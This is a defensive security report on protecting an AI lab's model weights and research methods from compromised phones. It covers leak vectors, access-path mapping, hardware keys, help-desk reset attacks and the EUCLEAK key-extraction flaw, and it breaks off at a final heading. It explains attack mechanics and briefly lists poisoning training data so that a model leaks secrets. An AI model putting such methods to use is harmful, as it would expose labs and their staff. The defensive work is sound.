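A research method may be short enough to describe in a paragraph. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. For example, they consider the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A cap on data transfer would not prevent such a leak. Other methods are much harder to pass on, such as a training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines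 of code.

How much is a stolen method worth? Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. Over a year, that is a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8.

At that rate, a competitor whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing power to get the same result. The estimate is an average for the whole field, so it does not measure the value of any single secret, and the pace may have changed since 2023.

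Anyone with suitable chips can use stolen weights immediately. Someone who steals a method still has to train a model with it, which takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. A thief with those resources can reuse the method in every later model, and one without them may still be able to sell it. Some methods lose their value within weeks because another laboratory discovers them too, while others stay valuable for years.

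### RAND's study of how methods leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out to list the ways an attacker might obtain such methods. They held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten in person and ten contributing remotely in their own time, and interviewed eight experts individually. They also searched the literature for real cases. The experts judged how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and how well defences would work against it. They then compared the two sets of ratings to find where their proposed defences were too weak or too strong.

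The result is a list of 44 attack vectors, or ways in, grouped into nine categories. The researchers took 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights. The other six are specific to methods:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through seemingly innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- devices hidden inside it
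- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

A compromised phone belongs to a class of attack called surveillance through other devices, which also includes headsets, wearables and the conference equipment in meeting rooms. Banning phones from a room therefore doesn't remove all the microphones an attacker could use.

The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category of threat. Here the term means obtaining secrets through people, using bribery, extortion, seduction, elicitation or planted job candidates. They also worried about employees letting something slip in conversation or at a conference. They judged some attacks feasible even for amateurs, including social engineering (tricking employees into helping an attack) and the use of carelessly exposed credentials.

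These are judgements about what attackers could do, and they don't show how often each kind of theft happens. The panel was small, and RAND lists only one participant under AI research. Participants also disagreed about soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted these were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The intelligence participants may know more about what states do, or they may favour such rooms because they are used to them.

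The ranking is no reason to worry less about phones. A spy who wants to get a researcher talking over dinner will do better if he already knows what she is working on and whom she resents, and he can learn both from her phone.

Keeping phones away from the weights may do little to protect the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect the two at different levels. In their example, a laboratory protects its weights at level 4, against standard operations by leading state hackers, and its methods only at level 2, against opportunistic professionals. At level 2, employees can discuss research on their phones if the company manages the phones and the channel is secure. The researchers restrict mobile email at level 3. They forbid staff to store or share sensitive methods through any mobile messaging service, including end-to-end encrypted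 ones, only at level 4.

A laboratory could therefore pass every test showing that access to its weights does not depend on employees' phones, and still lose its best ideas through those phones. Keeping all research conversations away from phones would be very disruptive, so the laboratory has to decide which few methods are important enough to protect this way and make sure the people who discuss them know which they are.

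## Finding and testing every path from a phone to the weights

A laboratory has to find out whether an attacker could get from any employee's phone to the weights. It has to check more than the login page, because there are usually other ways into an account, such as a password reset or a call to the help desk. *User account access graphs* (2019) introduced a way to draw all of them in one diagram, with arrows showing which accounts, devices and credentials give access to which others. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) used such diagrams to map the accounts of 20 volunteers. In eight of the 20 maps, the phone ranked highest on the paper's measure of how many routes run through each item.

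Those volunteers were private individuals, but the method also suits employers. *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025) treats an organisation's accounts, apps and devices as the same kind of network.

### Drawing the map

The security team starts at the weights and works backwards. Engineers use similar reasoning to find out how a complex system could fail, a method that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* describes in detail. For a laboratory, the procedure is:

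1. List every action that can read, copy or move the weights.
2. Write down what each action requires: a login, a particular device, someone's approval, or presence in a particular place.
3. For each requirement, list everything that can reset it or replace it. Do the same for each item on the new list, and continue until nothing new appears.
4. Mark everything that an implant on a phone could supply.

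The list of actions will be longer than most people expect. RAND (2024) considers five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and copies running on another organisation's premises. In each setting, some people can probably save a copy, restore a backup or change who has permission to do so.

Administrative tools belong on the list if they can run code on other people's machines. RAND describes a 2022 attack on Uber in which the attacker tricked his way past an authenticator app, used the stolen login to reach the company's portal for SentinelOne, a security product, and ran code on more machines from there. RAND was also particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets a few people bypass the normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons. Some of these people may work in the legal department, so a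 list that covers only researchers could miss them.

An attacker normally has to meet every requirement for an action, but can meet each one with any substitute that works. Suppose copying a model requires a manager's approval, which requires the manager's login. The help desk can reset that login, and it identifies callers by texting a code to their phones. An attacker who controls the manager's phone can therefore get the login reset and give the approval, even if the manager never uses the phone for work.

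A path can loop back to where it started. Seven of the 20 people Hammann and colleagues interviewed had loops in their maps, such as two email accounts that could each reset the other. An attacker who gets into either account can get into both, so the team can treat the pair as one item.

Written procedures are a poor guide to what happens in practice. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, had to experiment with Google's settings to find all the ways of logging in, because some options depend on others. They also cite a study by Amft and colleagues, who tested account recovery on 71 websites. The actual recovery process often differed from the documented one, and it sometimes bypassed the second proof of identity.

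Some services also add recovery checks when an attempt looks suspicious. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) found that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn did this, though Amazon and LinkedIn added only a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. An attacker using the employee's own phone may not look suspicious, so the team should record the easiest version of each check.

An attacker with an implant on a phone can read or use almost anything the owner can, and can even make calls from her number. But an open session may allow less than a full login. For example, an email app that stays logged in will show messages but may ask for the password before changing security settings. The team should also record the job of each phone's owner, because a help-desk worker's phone may give access to the tool that resets everyone else's login, and an on-call engineer's phone may be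 used to approve emergency requests.

### The formal test

Once the map is complete, the test has a yes-or-no answer. Let C be the set of things that an attacker controls. Then

Access(C) = yes

if those things are enough for at least one action that reads, copies or moves the weights. Otherwise Access(C) = no. Let P(i) be everything that employee i's phone can supply. The design passes if

Access(P(i)) = no, for every employee i.

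Anyone can buy a laptop or ring the help desk, so the attacker can always do these things too.

To check a design by hand, the team lists everything marked for one phone. It then keeps adding items whose requirements are all on the list until no more qualify. If the final list includes an action on the weights, the design fails.

The team can also write the map as a formula and simplify it. Büttner and Gruschka give the example of an account that opens with a remembered password plus either a tablet or a phone, or with the phone alone:

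(memory AND (tablet OR phone)) OR phone

Someone who has the phone doesn't need the password, so this reduces to

(memory AND tablet) OR phone.

Each part of the reduced formula is a minimal set of things that together open the account. The design fails if one phone can supply everything in any of these sets.

The test is whether the phone alone is enough to get in, not whether the owner needs it. In Büttner and Gruschka's survey of 94 Google users and 91 Apple users, one participant needed both a remembered password and a prompt on the phone. Losing the phone would lock that owner out, but a thief with only the phone couldn't log in. The survey found 26 accounts whose owners could be locked out if they lost their main phone, but this doesn't support Büttner and Gruschka's conclusion that someone with the phone could get into such accounts.

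A design that passes may still be fragile. Its margin is the smallest number of independent compromises, beyond the phone itself, that would let an attacker reach the weights. The margin is measured from whichever employee's phone helps the attacker most, and it is zero for a design that fails.

The margin is adapted from a measure by Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013). *k-Zero Day Safety* counts how many different unknown software flaws an attacker would need to reach a given target. Each flaw counts once, however often the attacker uses it. In the paper's example, two machines run the same remote-login service, so an attacker can use a single flaw in that service to break into one machine and then the other. If a filter blocks outsiders from the service on the first machine, the attacker needs another flaw as well.

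For the same reason, two phones that one exploit can infect are not independent, and two identical laptops may not be either. The margin also ignores difficulty, so bribing a contractor and breaking into a guarded data centre each count as one. Wang and colleagues prove that finding the exact count can be impractical for a large network, but checking whether it reaches a small fixed number is much easier. A laboratory can therefore set a target, such as a margin of two, and check only that.

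### Six paths in an invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory lets its researchers log in from any computer and start jobs that read the weights. In an emergency, an on-call engineer can approve a request to copy a model to another cluster. Some researchers use a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code, which has the same permissions on the cluster as they do. The security team finds six paths to the weights.

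| Path | What it requires | What a phone supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push login | The password and a tap on "approve" | Both, because staff save the password on their phones | Fails |
| Synced passkey | The passkey | A copy of it | Fails |
| Hardware key | The key and its PIN | Neither | Passes |
| Help-desk reset | A call from the employee's number and a texted code | Both | Fails |
| On-call approval | A request in work chat and the on-call engineer's approval | Both, if the phone is the on-call engineer's | Fails |
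| Coding agent | A session in the agent's phone app | The session | Fails |

As a formula:

Access = (password AND push approval) OR passkey OR (key AND PIN) OR (call AND code) OR (request AND on-call approval) OR agent session

The phone of a researcher who uses the agent satisfies four of the six parts, and any one of them is enough.

The team fixes the obvious failures first. It turns off push login and synced passkeys, so everyone now logs in with a hardware key. On-call engineers must approve requests from their work laptops, also with a key. The agent's phone app can show progress but no longer accepts instructions. The help desk keeps its old procedure, because nobody thinks of the help desk as a way to log in.

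The emergency path now needs a key and PIN like any other login, so it adds nothing to the formula, which has shrunk to

Access = (key AND PIN) OR (call AND code).

An attacker who controls any researcher's phone can still reach the weights through the help desk. He can call from her number, read back the code texted to it, and have his own hardware key registered to her account. He can then log in to the cluster as her, using the strongest login method the company offers.

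Hammann and colleagues use the term "backdoor" for a recovery method that lets in an attacker whom the normal login would have stopped. A backdoor into a central login service is also a backdoor into every system that relies on it.

Backdoors of this kind seem to be common in private accounts. Büttner and Gruschka scored each account by its weakest way in, and none of the 94 Google accounts got the top score, which required adding a security key and turning off every recovery method. Most accounts got the lowest score because of a recovery email address. The scoring method partly explains this result, since the researchers gave every such address the lowest score without checking how well its owner protected it.

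The help desk cannot solve the problem just by being more careful. As Black Hat's *Lost and Found* (2025), a conference talk on account recovery, points out, a malicious request can look genuine, and the service has no way to verify that it is. The team therefore adds a rule that the help desk must call the employee's manager before any reset:

Access = (key AND PIN) OR (call AND code AND manager's confirmation)

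An attacker can no longer reach the weights with one compromised phone, so the design passes. It still fails if he has both the researcher's phone and her manager's, which is quite possible if he is working through a list of staff.

The laboratory's 400 phones make 79,800 pairs and more than ten million groups of three, but the team doesn't have to test them all, because gaining another phone never makes an attacker weaker. If an attacker who controls all 400 phones can't reach the weights, neither can one who controls fewer. If he can, the team looks for the smallest group of phones that gives him access and starts its repairs there.

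To pass this stricter test, the laboratory makes employees collect replacement keys in person from someone who checks their identity. It now finds no path to the weights, even when it assumes that all 400 phones are compromised together.

However, the margin is only one, because an attacker who takes over a researcher's laptop can wait until she logs in and then use her session. The six paths did not include this one, which involves no phone, so a team has to map paths without phones too if it wants to know its margin. If every read of the weights also needed a colleague's approval from a second laptop, the margin would rise to two, as long as one exploit could not take over both laptops.

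### Checking the map with an exercise

The map contains only the paths the team has thought of, so the laboratory should also have testers look for others. For SL3, RAND recommends testing by an elite external team that has expanded access and pays particular attention to the weights and authentication. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that American intelligence agencies and military hackers attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, including with insiders' credentials. A laboratory can also run a simpler exercise itself.

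Senior managers first authorise the exercise in writing, name the systems the testers may touch and decide who can stop the exercise. The security team then sets up a spare phone with accounts for a stand-in employee. The testers get full use of the phone, plus every password and key that an implant could copy from it. This protects real employees' private messages, but the stand-in's account must have the same permissions and recovery options as a real one, or the testers will miss fallback ways to log in.

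The testers look for a harmless marker file instead of the weights, kept in the same storage under the same access rules. Help-desk staff and approvers should know that the laboratory runs such exercises, but not when. The testers try every path on the map and then spend some time looking for new ones. They repeat the exercise for each job whose phone has different permissions, and again with several phones at once.

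The laboratory's own records may reveal forgotten paths before the testers even start. The team should examine:

- which login method each successful login to the cluster used
- every login method or device that someone added or reset, and how staff checked that person's identity
- every approval, and the device it came from
- instructions to coding agents, and where they came from
- reads and copies of the weights, and changes to who may make them

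If the company believes that everyone uses hardware keys, a single login without one means that the map is incomplete.

The defenses fail the exercise if the testers read, copy or move the marker file. They also fail if the testers register a new login method, get an existing one reset, approve a request as somebody else or make an agent run a command that could reach the weights. Each of these counts as a failure even if the testers stop there, because a real attacker would continue. It is also a failure if any session still reaches the cluster after the team switches off the spare phone. Reading the stand-in's chat is not a failure, since an implant can do that on any phone with a chat app.

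If a help-desk worker refuses a tester's reset request because the caller sounds wrong, but the rules would have allowed the reset, the laboratory should still count it as a failure, because the next worker may be less alert. The team should also try to use the records alone to work out what the testers did. If it can't, it would probably miss a real attacker doing the same.

If testers find nothing, they may only have run out of time or ideas. The team should update the map and repeat the exercise after any change that could add a path, such as a new coding agent or a different help-desk supplier.

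### Responding to a suspected compromise

When an employee receives a spyware warning, the security team can look up everything marked for her phone on the same map and assume the attacker has it.

*A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) divides what happens after the compromise of a private account into five phases: discovering the compromise, recovering the account, limiting access, restoring service and preventing a repeat. A private user may have to recover the account before she can shut anyone else out. A laboratory already controls its employees' accounts, so it can limit access immediately and leave recovery until last. A sensible order is:

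1. Remove the employee's permission to reach the weights, in the storage system itself. Stop her running jobs and agents, and cancel any approvals that she has given but nobody has yet used.
2. Suspend her account at the login service and block all resets and new devices. Otherwise the attacker can add login methods while the team is removing them.
3. End every open session, starting with the systems closest to the weights, and cancel any access keys that she or her programs created. Suspending an account does not always end sessions that are already open.
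4. Delete every login method that the phone held, and every method or device added since the phone could first have been compromised. If nobody knows when that was, check them all with her in person.
5. Undo other lasting changes, such as email forwarding rules, linked chat devices, new permissions and scheduled jobs.
6. Replace any passwords or access keys that she could read in chat or email, including other people's.
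7. Give her new login methods in person, on a device that the team trusts.

The team should not wait for proof, because it can take the first three steps within minutes and easily reverse them if the alarm is false. If the laboratory has passed the phone test, the first step guards against a mistake in the map. The team should also check the phones of her close colleagues, in case she is one of several targets.

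Someone should warn the employee in person or, if she is travelling, through a colleague who is with her. They should talk away from both their phones, and nobody should call or message the suspect phone. An attacker who sees the warning may immediately use whatever access he still has, or remove the implant and the evidence with it. He can also reply in her name that everything is fine. Work chat is no safer if she has the app on her phone, even if she normally reads messages on a laptop.

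The employee should not use the suspect phone to set up her new login methods. If she uses it to scan the QR code for a new authenticator, the attacker can copy the new secret. If the help desk confirms her identity by texting the phone, the reply may come from the attacker.

The employee should hand over the phone without restarting or updating it, to preserve any traces of the implant. The phone may still be recording, so the investigators should keep it away from their conversations.

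Wiping the phone does not replace revoking access, because copied secrets, sessions on the attacker's own computer and devices he has added to the employee's accounts all still work afterward.

The team cannot revoke what the attacker has learned about the laboratory. It can make some of that knowledge out of date by changing the on-call rota or pairing approvers differently, but the attacker will still know who works on the models and what those people are like.

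## Logging in with hardware security keys

To take the phone out of login, a laboratory has to keep each employee's private key in another device and refuse every login made without that device. Most organisations that do this use hardware security keys, which work through WebAuthn, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard behind passkeys. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) allows the private key to be stored in ordinary software, in a secure chip inside a computer or phone, or in a separate device. A login service that uses WebAuthn will therefore accept phones too, unless the laboratory configures it to refuse them.

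### Registering a key

Suppose a researcher registers a new hardware key with the laboratory's login service:

1. She plugs the key into her work laptop and opens the service's registration page, having already proved who she is.
2. The service sends her browser a challenge, which is a string of random bytes (32 of them in W3C's example). It also sends its own name, an identifier for her account and a list of the signature methods it accepts.
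3. The browser checks that the page really belongs to the website named in the request, then passes the request to the key.
4. The key waits for her touch. If the service requires a PIN, the key checks that as well.
5. The key generates a new key pair for this account on this website. The private key never leaves it.
6. The key returns the public key, a label called a credential ID and, if the service asked for one, an attestation showing what kind of device it is.
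7. The service checks the response and stores the public key and the label with her account.

The main risk is a weak identity check before an employee registers a security key. W3C's example lets a user register one after an ordinary password login. If a laboratory allowed that, an attacker with a stolen password could register his own key, and his later logins would look like those of an employee using a hardware key.

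### Logging in with it

When she next logs in, the service sends a new challenge along with the labels of the keys it has on record for her. The browser notes the address of the page she is on. The hardware key looks for a key pair that it made for that website, and finds none if she is on a fake page with a similar name. She types her PIN into the laptop and touches the key, which then computes

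signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C)).

C is the browser's short record of the challenge and the page's address. SHA-256 is a hash function that reduces C to a fixed length. A is a record written by the key, containing a hash of the website's name, markers for the touch and the PIN check, and a counter that many keys increase with each signature. The symbol ‖ means joining the two pieces end to end.

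The service then checks that:

- the challenge in C is the one it has just issued
- the address in C and the hashed name in A are its own
- the markers in A show both a touch and a PIN check
- the signature matches the public key it stored at registration
- the counter has gone up since the last login, if the key keeps one (a lower number suggests that somebody has copied the key)

An attacker who controls the researcher's phone can open the real login page on his own computer, enter her username and receive a challenge. But he can't use the phone to sign the challenge, because the private key is in a separate device on her desk or keyring. The service also doesn't send the phone a code he could read or a prompt he could approve.

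The attacker may know the PIN for the employee's hardware key, perhaps because she chose the same one as her phone's passcode. He can't log in with the PIN alone, because the service doesn't use it. The PIN only unlocks the key, so it is useful only to someone who has the key or controls the computer it is plugged into.

The PIN matters if a thief steals the key. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's current rules for login, requires at least four characters and recommends six. The device must lock after no more than ten wrong guesses in a row. Ten guesses give a thief a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit PIN, or 1 in 1,000 for a four-digit one. People don't choose PINs at random, so the rules also recommend blocking common ones such as 123456.

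### The government's assurance levels

The same rules, published by NIST as SP 800-63B-4, define three authentication assurance levels (AALs). The rules apply to US government systems other than national security systems, but any company may adopt them.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof required | One factor | Two factors | Two factors, including a cryptographic key |
| Resistance to phishing | Not required | The service must offer it | Required |
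| Private key that software can copy | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Longest time before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |

A synced passkey can reach AAL2 because it resists phishing and NIST accepts the device's face, fingerprint or PIN check as a second factor. Syncing requires an exportable private key, which AAL3 does not allow.

Temoshok and colleagues call a cryptographic key non-exportable if protected hardware generates, stores and uses it, and software on the host computer can neither read it nor reprogram the hardware to release it. A hardware security key, a laptop's security chip and a phone's secure area can all hold such keys.

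AAL3 therefore does not guarantee that access is independent of the phone. An employee could meet it with a passkey in her phone's chip, and an implant may still be able to use that passkey. She may even log in on a laptop by scanning a QR code with the phone, provided that the wireless link between the two has a range of no more than 240 metres, the maximum NIST expected for Bluetooth. NIST wants to stop attackers copying the private key, but a laboratory also has to stop them using it through the phone, so it needs AAL3 plus a rule that the private key must be in a separate device.

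### Accepting only approved models

The login service can enforce that rule with attestation. The maker of a hardware key puts a signing key and a certificate inside it at the factory. During registration, the device uses this factory key to sign the new public key along with data from the current exchange. In an older format that W3C still supports, the device signs the hashed website name, the hash of the browser's record, the credential ID and the new public key. The service verifies the signature and checks that the certificate comes from a maker it trusts and that the device model is on its approved list.

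Because the signature covers this registration, an attacker cannot attach an attestation from a real hardware key to a passkey made in software. But the laboratory has to ask for attestation; otherwise, the service receives an empty statement and cannot reliably tell a hardware key from a phone. Temoshok and colleagues recommend attestation for systems used by federal staff and contractors.

Attestation normally identifies a hardware key's model, not the individual device, because makers put the same factory key into large batches to protect their customers' privacy. Attestation will stop an employee from registering her phone, but not an attacker who has got into her account and bought an approved hardware key from a shop. To stop him, the laboratory can turn off self-service registration and have its own staff register every key. Some makers also sell keys whose attestation identifies the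 individual device to the employer.

### How many keys, and how they connect

Each employee needs at least two keys, because people lose them. Suppose, for illustration, that each key has a 5% chance of being lost in a year. If 400 employees have one key each, about 20 of them will be locked out every year. If they have two each and lose them independently, about one will be locked out (400 × 0.05 × 0.05), and fewer still if they replace lost keys promptly. If they keep both keys on the same keyring, about 20 will still be locked out, because they will lose both keys together.

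A sensible arrangement is for the employee to carry one key and keep another in a locked drawer or safe at the office. Someone who works in two places may want a third. Each extra key is one more that could be stolen, though a thief would also need the PIN to use it.

Keys connect by USB, and many also connect by NFC, the short-range radio in contactless bank cards. Temoshok and colleagues treat wired connections as trustworthy because attackers have few ways to attack them, whereas an attacker could eavesdrop on a wireless connection or relay it elsewhere. They require encryption for a PIN sent over NFC and for the whole exchange over longer-range links such as Bluetooth.

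NFC's bigger problem for a laboratory worried about phones is that it makes the key easy to use with one. If a researcher taps her key on her phone to read her work email, an implant on the phone can steal the resulting session. While the key and phone are in contact, the implant can also send the key its own signature request. Many keys count being held against a reader as a touch, so in principle an implant could request a signature from a key in the same pocket as the phone. Requiring a PIN at every login should prevent that, as long as she has never typed the PIN into the phone.

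USB-only keys have no radio, but a USB-C key can still plug into many phones. Whichever plug the keys have, there should be a rule against using work keys with phones, and the login service should enforce it by blocking phone logins to anything that leads to the weights.

### Smart cards

Smart cards are the older alternative. US government employees and military staff carry cards that hold a private key and a certificate, and they log in by inserting the card into a reader and entering a PIN.

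Government cards have one technical advantage over WebAuthn. A WebAuthn signature is tied to the website's name, so it could fail to protect a user if an attacker obtained a fraudulent certificate for that name and intercepted the user's connection. Government cards sign messages unique to one encrypted connection, so an attacker who intercepts the signature cannot use it on another. Temoshok and colleagues consider the cards' method more secure, though they accept both as resistant to phishing.

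Cards are also easier to cancel than WebAuthn keys. The issuer can cancel a card by adding its certificate to a central revocation list, but a WebAuthn key has to be removed from each website separately. NIST suggests having people log in through one central service, as most laboratories already do, so that there are fewer records to remove.

Smart cards require the laboratory to run or buy a certificate authority, the system that issues the cards' certificates. Anyone who takes over that system can issue themselves a card in a researcher's name, so it belongs on the map of paths to the weights. A laboratory that already uses smart cards for its doors and computers has little reason to switch to hardware keys. For a laboratory starting from nothing, hardware keys are simpler to run and offer the same protection against a compromised phone.

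### Handing out the keys

In W3C's example of workplace enrolment, an employer posts an employee a security key with a passkey already on it and sends her a temporary PIN separately, for instance as a message to her phone. An attacker who had compromised the phone would get the PIN, and perhaps the delivery notice, but would still have to intercept the parcel. A laboratory whose staff come to an office can avoid this risk by handing them their keys in person.

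A member of the security team checks the new employee's identity documents against the record made when the company hired her. He gives her two keys from a locked stock and watches her register both on a managed laptop. Both leave their phones outside the room so that no phone microphone or camera is nearby when she sets her PIN. Before she leaves, she logs in once with each key, because an untested spare may not work when she needs it.

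The team should keep a photograph or another biometric record of the employee from the enrollment meeting. If she later loses both keys, staff can compare the person in front of them with that record.

### Switching off everything else

A hardware key adds little if the login page also offers a weaker way to log in, because an attacker will choose that instead. Once both of an employee's keys work, the laboratory should remove text-message codes, authenticator apps, push approval, synced passkeys and QR-code login from her account. It should also look for old programs that still accept a password alone and for emergency accounts that nobody has reviewed.

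The government's rules leave a gap because somebody who can log in only at AAL2 could add another AAL2 method to an account that also has a hardware key. Temoshok and colleagues require anyone adding a login method to log in at the highest level the account supports or the level at which the new method will be used, whichever is lower. That suits a public service that wants flexibility, but a laboratory should allow nothing below AAL3 on any account that can reach the weights, and require a hardware key for every change.

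The rules require the service to record every login method on each account and the dates when it was added or changed. The security team can search that record for leftover login methods and for any method that was added without a matching visit to the enrolment desk.

### When someone loses her keys

Account recovery is the easiest way for phones to become part of the login process again. Sooner or later an employee will lose both keys on a trip and need to work the next morning, and an attacker can ask for the same help the company gives her.

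Compliance with AAL3 does not solve this. For most AAL3 accounts, Temoshok and colleagues allow the same recovery methods as for AAL2:

- two recovery codes of different kinds, chosen from a code the user saved at enrolment, a code sent to her by text, phone call, email or post, and a code sent to a trusted contact
- one such code plus a single login factor already on the account
- a repeat of the original identity check

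An attacker cannot recover the account by reading one texted code and one emailed code, because they count as the same kind of code. But a password counts as a single login factor, so if the researcher has saved the account's password on her phone, the attacker can combine it with a texted code and recover an AAL3 account from the phone alone. He can do the same if she photographed the recovery code she was supposed to keep on paper.

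The stricter rule applies to people whose identity the organisation checked at the highest level, in a supervised on-site meeting where it recorded a biometric. They must match that biometric to recover their account. Laboratories already meet most of their employees in person, so they can adopt this rule with little extra effort.

An employee who has a spare key doesn't need account recovery when she loses her main one. She logs in with the spare, cancels the lost key and collects another. An attacker who has compromised her phone gains nothing from the loss, because nobody resets her login. The spare only helps if she can get to it, so someone who travels for a month might keep one in a hotel safe and accept some risk of theft.

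If she has lost both, re-enrolment in person is the safest option. Staff at the office compare her with the record from her enrolment and give her two new keys. An impostor would have to turn up in person and look like her. Re-enrolment can take days for someone abroad. In the meantime, the laboratory can give her limited access that includes email but not the weights, or it can send her to another office that holds a copy of her record. Temoshok and colleagues expect recovery to be rare and less convenient than an ordinary login, and accept that it may involve long waits.

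A colleague can also vouch for an employee who has lost her keys. In the government's version, the service sends a code to a trusted contact, who passes it on to her. An attacker who controls her phone can message that contact from her account, say that she has lost her keys and ask for the code. It is safer for the colleague to meet her in person and then confirm the loss from his own work laptop with his own hardware key. Someone could still bribe or deceive him, so access to the weights should require two such colleagues, and she should not choose either of them.

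A help-desk call is the weakest of the four options, because an attacker with the employee's phone can call from her number and answer personal questions using her messages. Recognising her voice is no better, since Temoshok and colleagues forbid even automated voice comparison as a biometric check, and a help-desk worker on a bad line will hardly do better than the software.

### Attacks through the help desk

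The hackers who fooled Electronic Arts' IT support claimed to have lost a phone. In August 2023, an attacker apparently needed even less of a story to fool the help desk of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. Clorox described the calls in a lawsuit it filed in California in July 2025 against Cognizant, the contractor that ran the help desk. According to the complaint, the caller said he had no password, and an agent gave him one without checking who he was. Agents also reset the second factor of the employee he was impersonating. He then obtained the login of a second employee, who worked in IT security, in the same way.

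Clorox estimated its losses at about $380 million and wants Cognizant to pay them. That gives it a reason to portray the agents as careless, but its complaint quotes transcripts of the calls. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, not to manage security, and that it had performed those services reasonably.

In the same month, the login company Okta warned of similar attacks on several of its American customers, in which callers had persuaded help desks to reset every second factor on highly privileged accounts. A hardware key would not have protected those accounts if the help desk could remove it on request.

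Better training would have stopped the Clorox caller, if the complaint is accurate, but it would not reliably stop a well-prepared caller who has the employee's phone. The laboratory should therefore take away the help desk's power to reset these accounts. Help-desk staff can still suspend an account, cancel a lost key and book an appointment at the enrolment desk, but the software should not let them add a login method.

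Reporting a lost key should be much easier than regaining access after losing one. Temoshok and colleagues let users report the loss with a single authentication factor, and require the service to disable the key promptly. An attacker could abuse this to lock a researcher out for a day, but that would do much less harm than letting the attacker in.

They also require notifying the user after every recovery. If the notice goes only to her email, an attacker on her phone can delete it before she reads it, so her manager and the security team should receive it too.

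### Results from companies that use keys

The best-known evidence for hardware keys comes from Google. In July 2018, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that the company had required all of its more than 85,000 employees to use them since early 2017. Google told him that no takeovers of work accounts had been reported or confirmed since then. That is a striking record for such a large target, but it is self-reported and has no control group. Google was also improving its other defences, and a successful attack may have gone unnoticed.

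In 2019, Google published research with New York University and the University of California, San Diego, comparing login methods. Text-message codes blocked 76% of targeted attacks on Google accounts, and prompts on a phone blocked 90%. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. People who choose security keys are probably more careful than average, so this result likely overstates the protection the keys themselves provide.

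Attacks on Cloudflare and Twilio came closer to a natural experiment. In July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received text messages linking to a fake login page, and three of them typed in their passwords. The attackers could not log in because every employee used a hardware key and the fake page could not get a valid signature. Twilio, a communications company, suffered a very similar attack at about the same time and lost customer data. Employees at both companies made the same mistake, so training explains little of the difference in outcome.

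All of this evidence concerns phishing. Nobody seems to have published a field trial in which attackers controlled employees' phones and then tried to log in to accounts protected by hardware keys. The argument that keys protect against a compromised phone is based on how the exchange works, which a laboratory can check for itself with the spare-phone exercise.

### The 2024 flaw

In 2024 NinjaLab, a hardware-security research company, showed how to extract the private key from the chip in YubiKey 5 Series keys, using an attack it named EUCLEAK. NinjaLab considers the series the most widely used line of hardware keys.

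The affected keys sign with a method called ECDSA. For each signature the chip picks a secret random number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n.

Here d is the private key, h is a hash of the message, r is a number derived from k, and n is a public constant. The values r and s together form the signature, so anyone who receives it knows them. Someone who also learns k for just one signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

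d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

The chip's maker, Infineon, had written the step that calculates k⁻¹ so that its timing varied with the numbers involved. A probe held close to the chip could pick up that timing from its electromagnetic emissions. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab worked out the flaw on a programmable card with a similar chip, then exploited it on a YubiKey 5Ci with a few minutes of measurements. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest level.

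Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10. The company, which makes the YubiKey, says an attacker needs physical possession of the key, specialised equipment and knowledge of the target accounts. These requirements would stop most criminals, but not a state. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks with equipment built in its own laboratory.

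An attacker could use location data from a compromised phone to learn when the researcher goes swimming and leaves her keys in a locker. But somebody still has to take the security key, measure it and return it before she notices. If she keeps using the original after the attacker has used his copy, the counter may reveal the copy, provided that the key keeps one and the service checks it.

YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 (released in May 2024) or later no longer use the faulty code. Older keys stay vulnerable until their owners replace them, according to CyberInsider's *Yubico Discloses Unfixable Cryptographic Flaw on Some YubiKeys*. NinjaLab advises that even an affected key is safer than none. That is good advice for the public, but a laboratory that expects state attackers should replace its old keys and, where the attestation distinguishes the versions, refuse to register more of them.

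Buying keys from a second maker gives limited protection because both makers may use the same code. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reports that some of the company's keys had the same flaw because they used the same Infineon code. NinjaLab also lists Infineon's security chips for computers as affected. A laboratory that wants keys with different underlying technology has to ask who made each key's chip and who wrote its cryptographic software.

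### A compromised laptop

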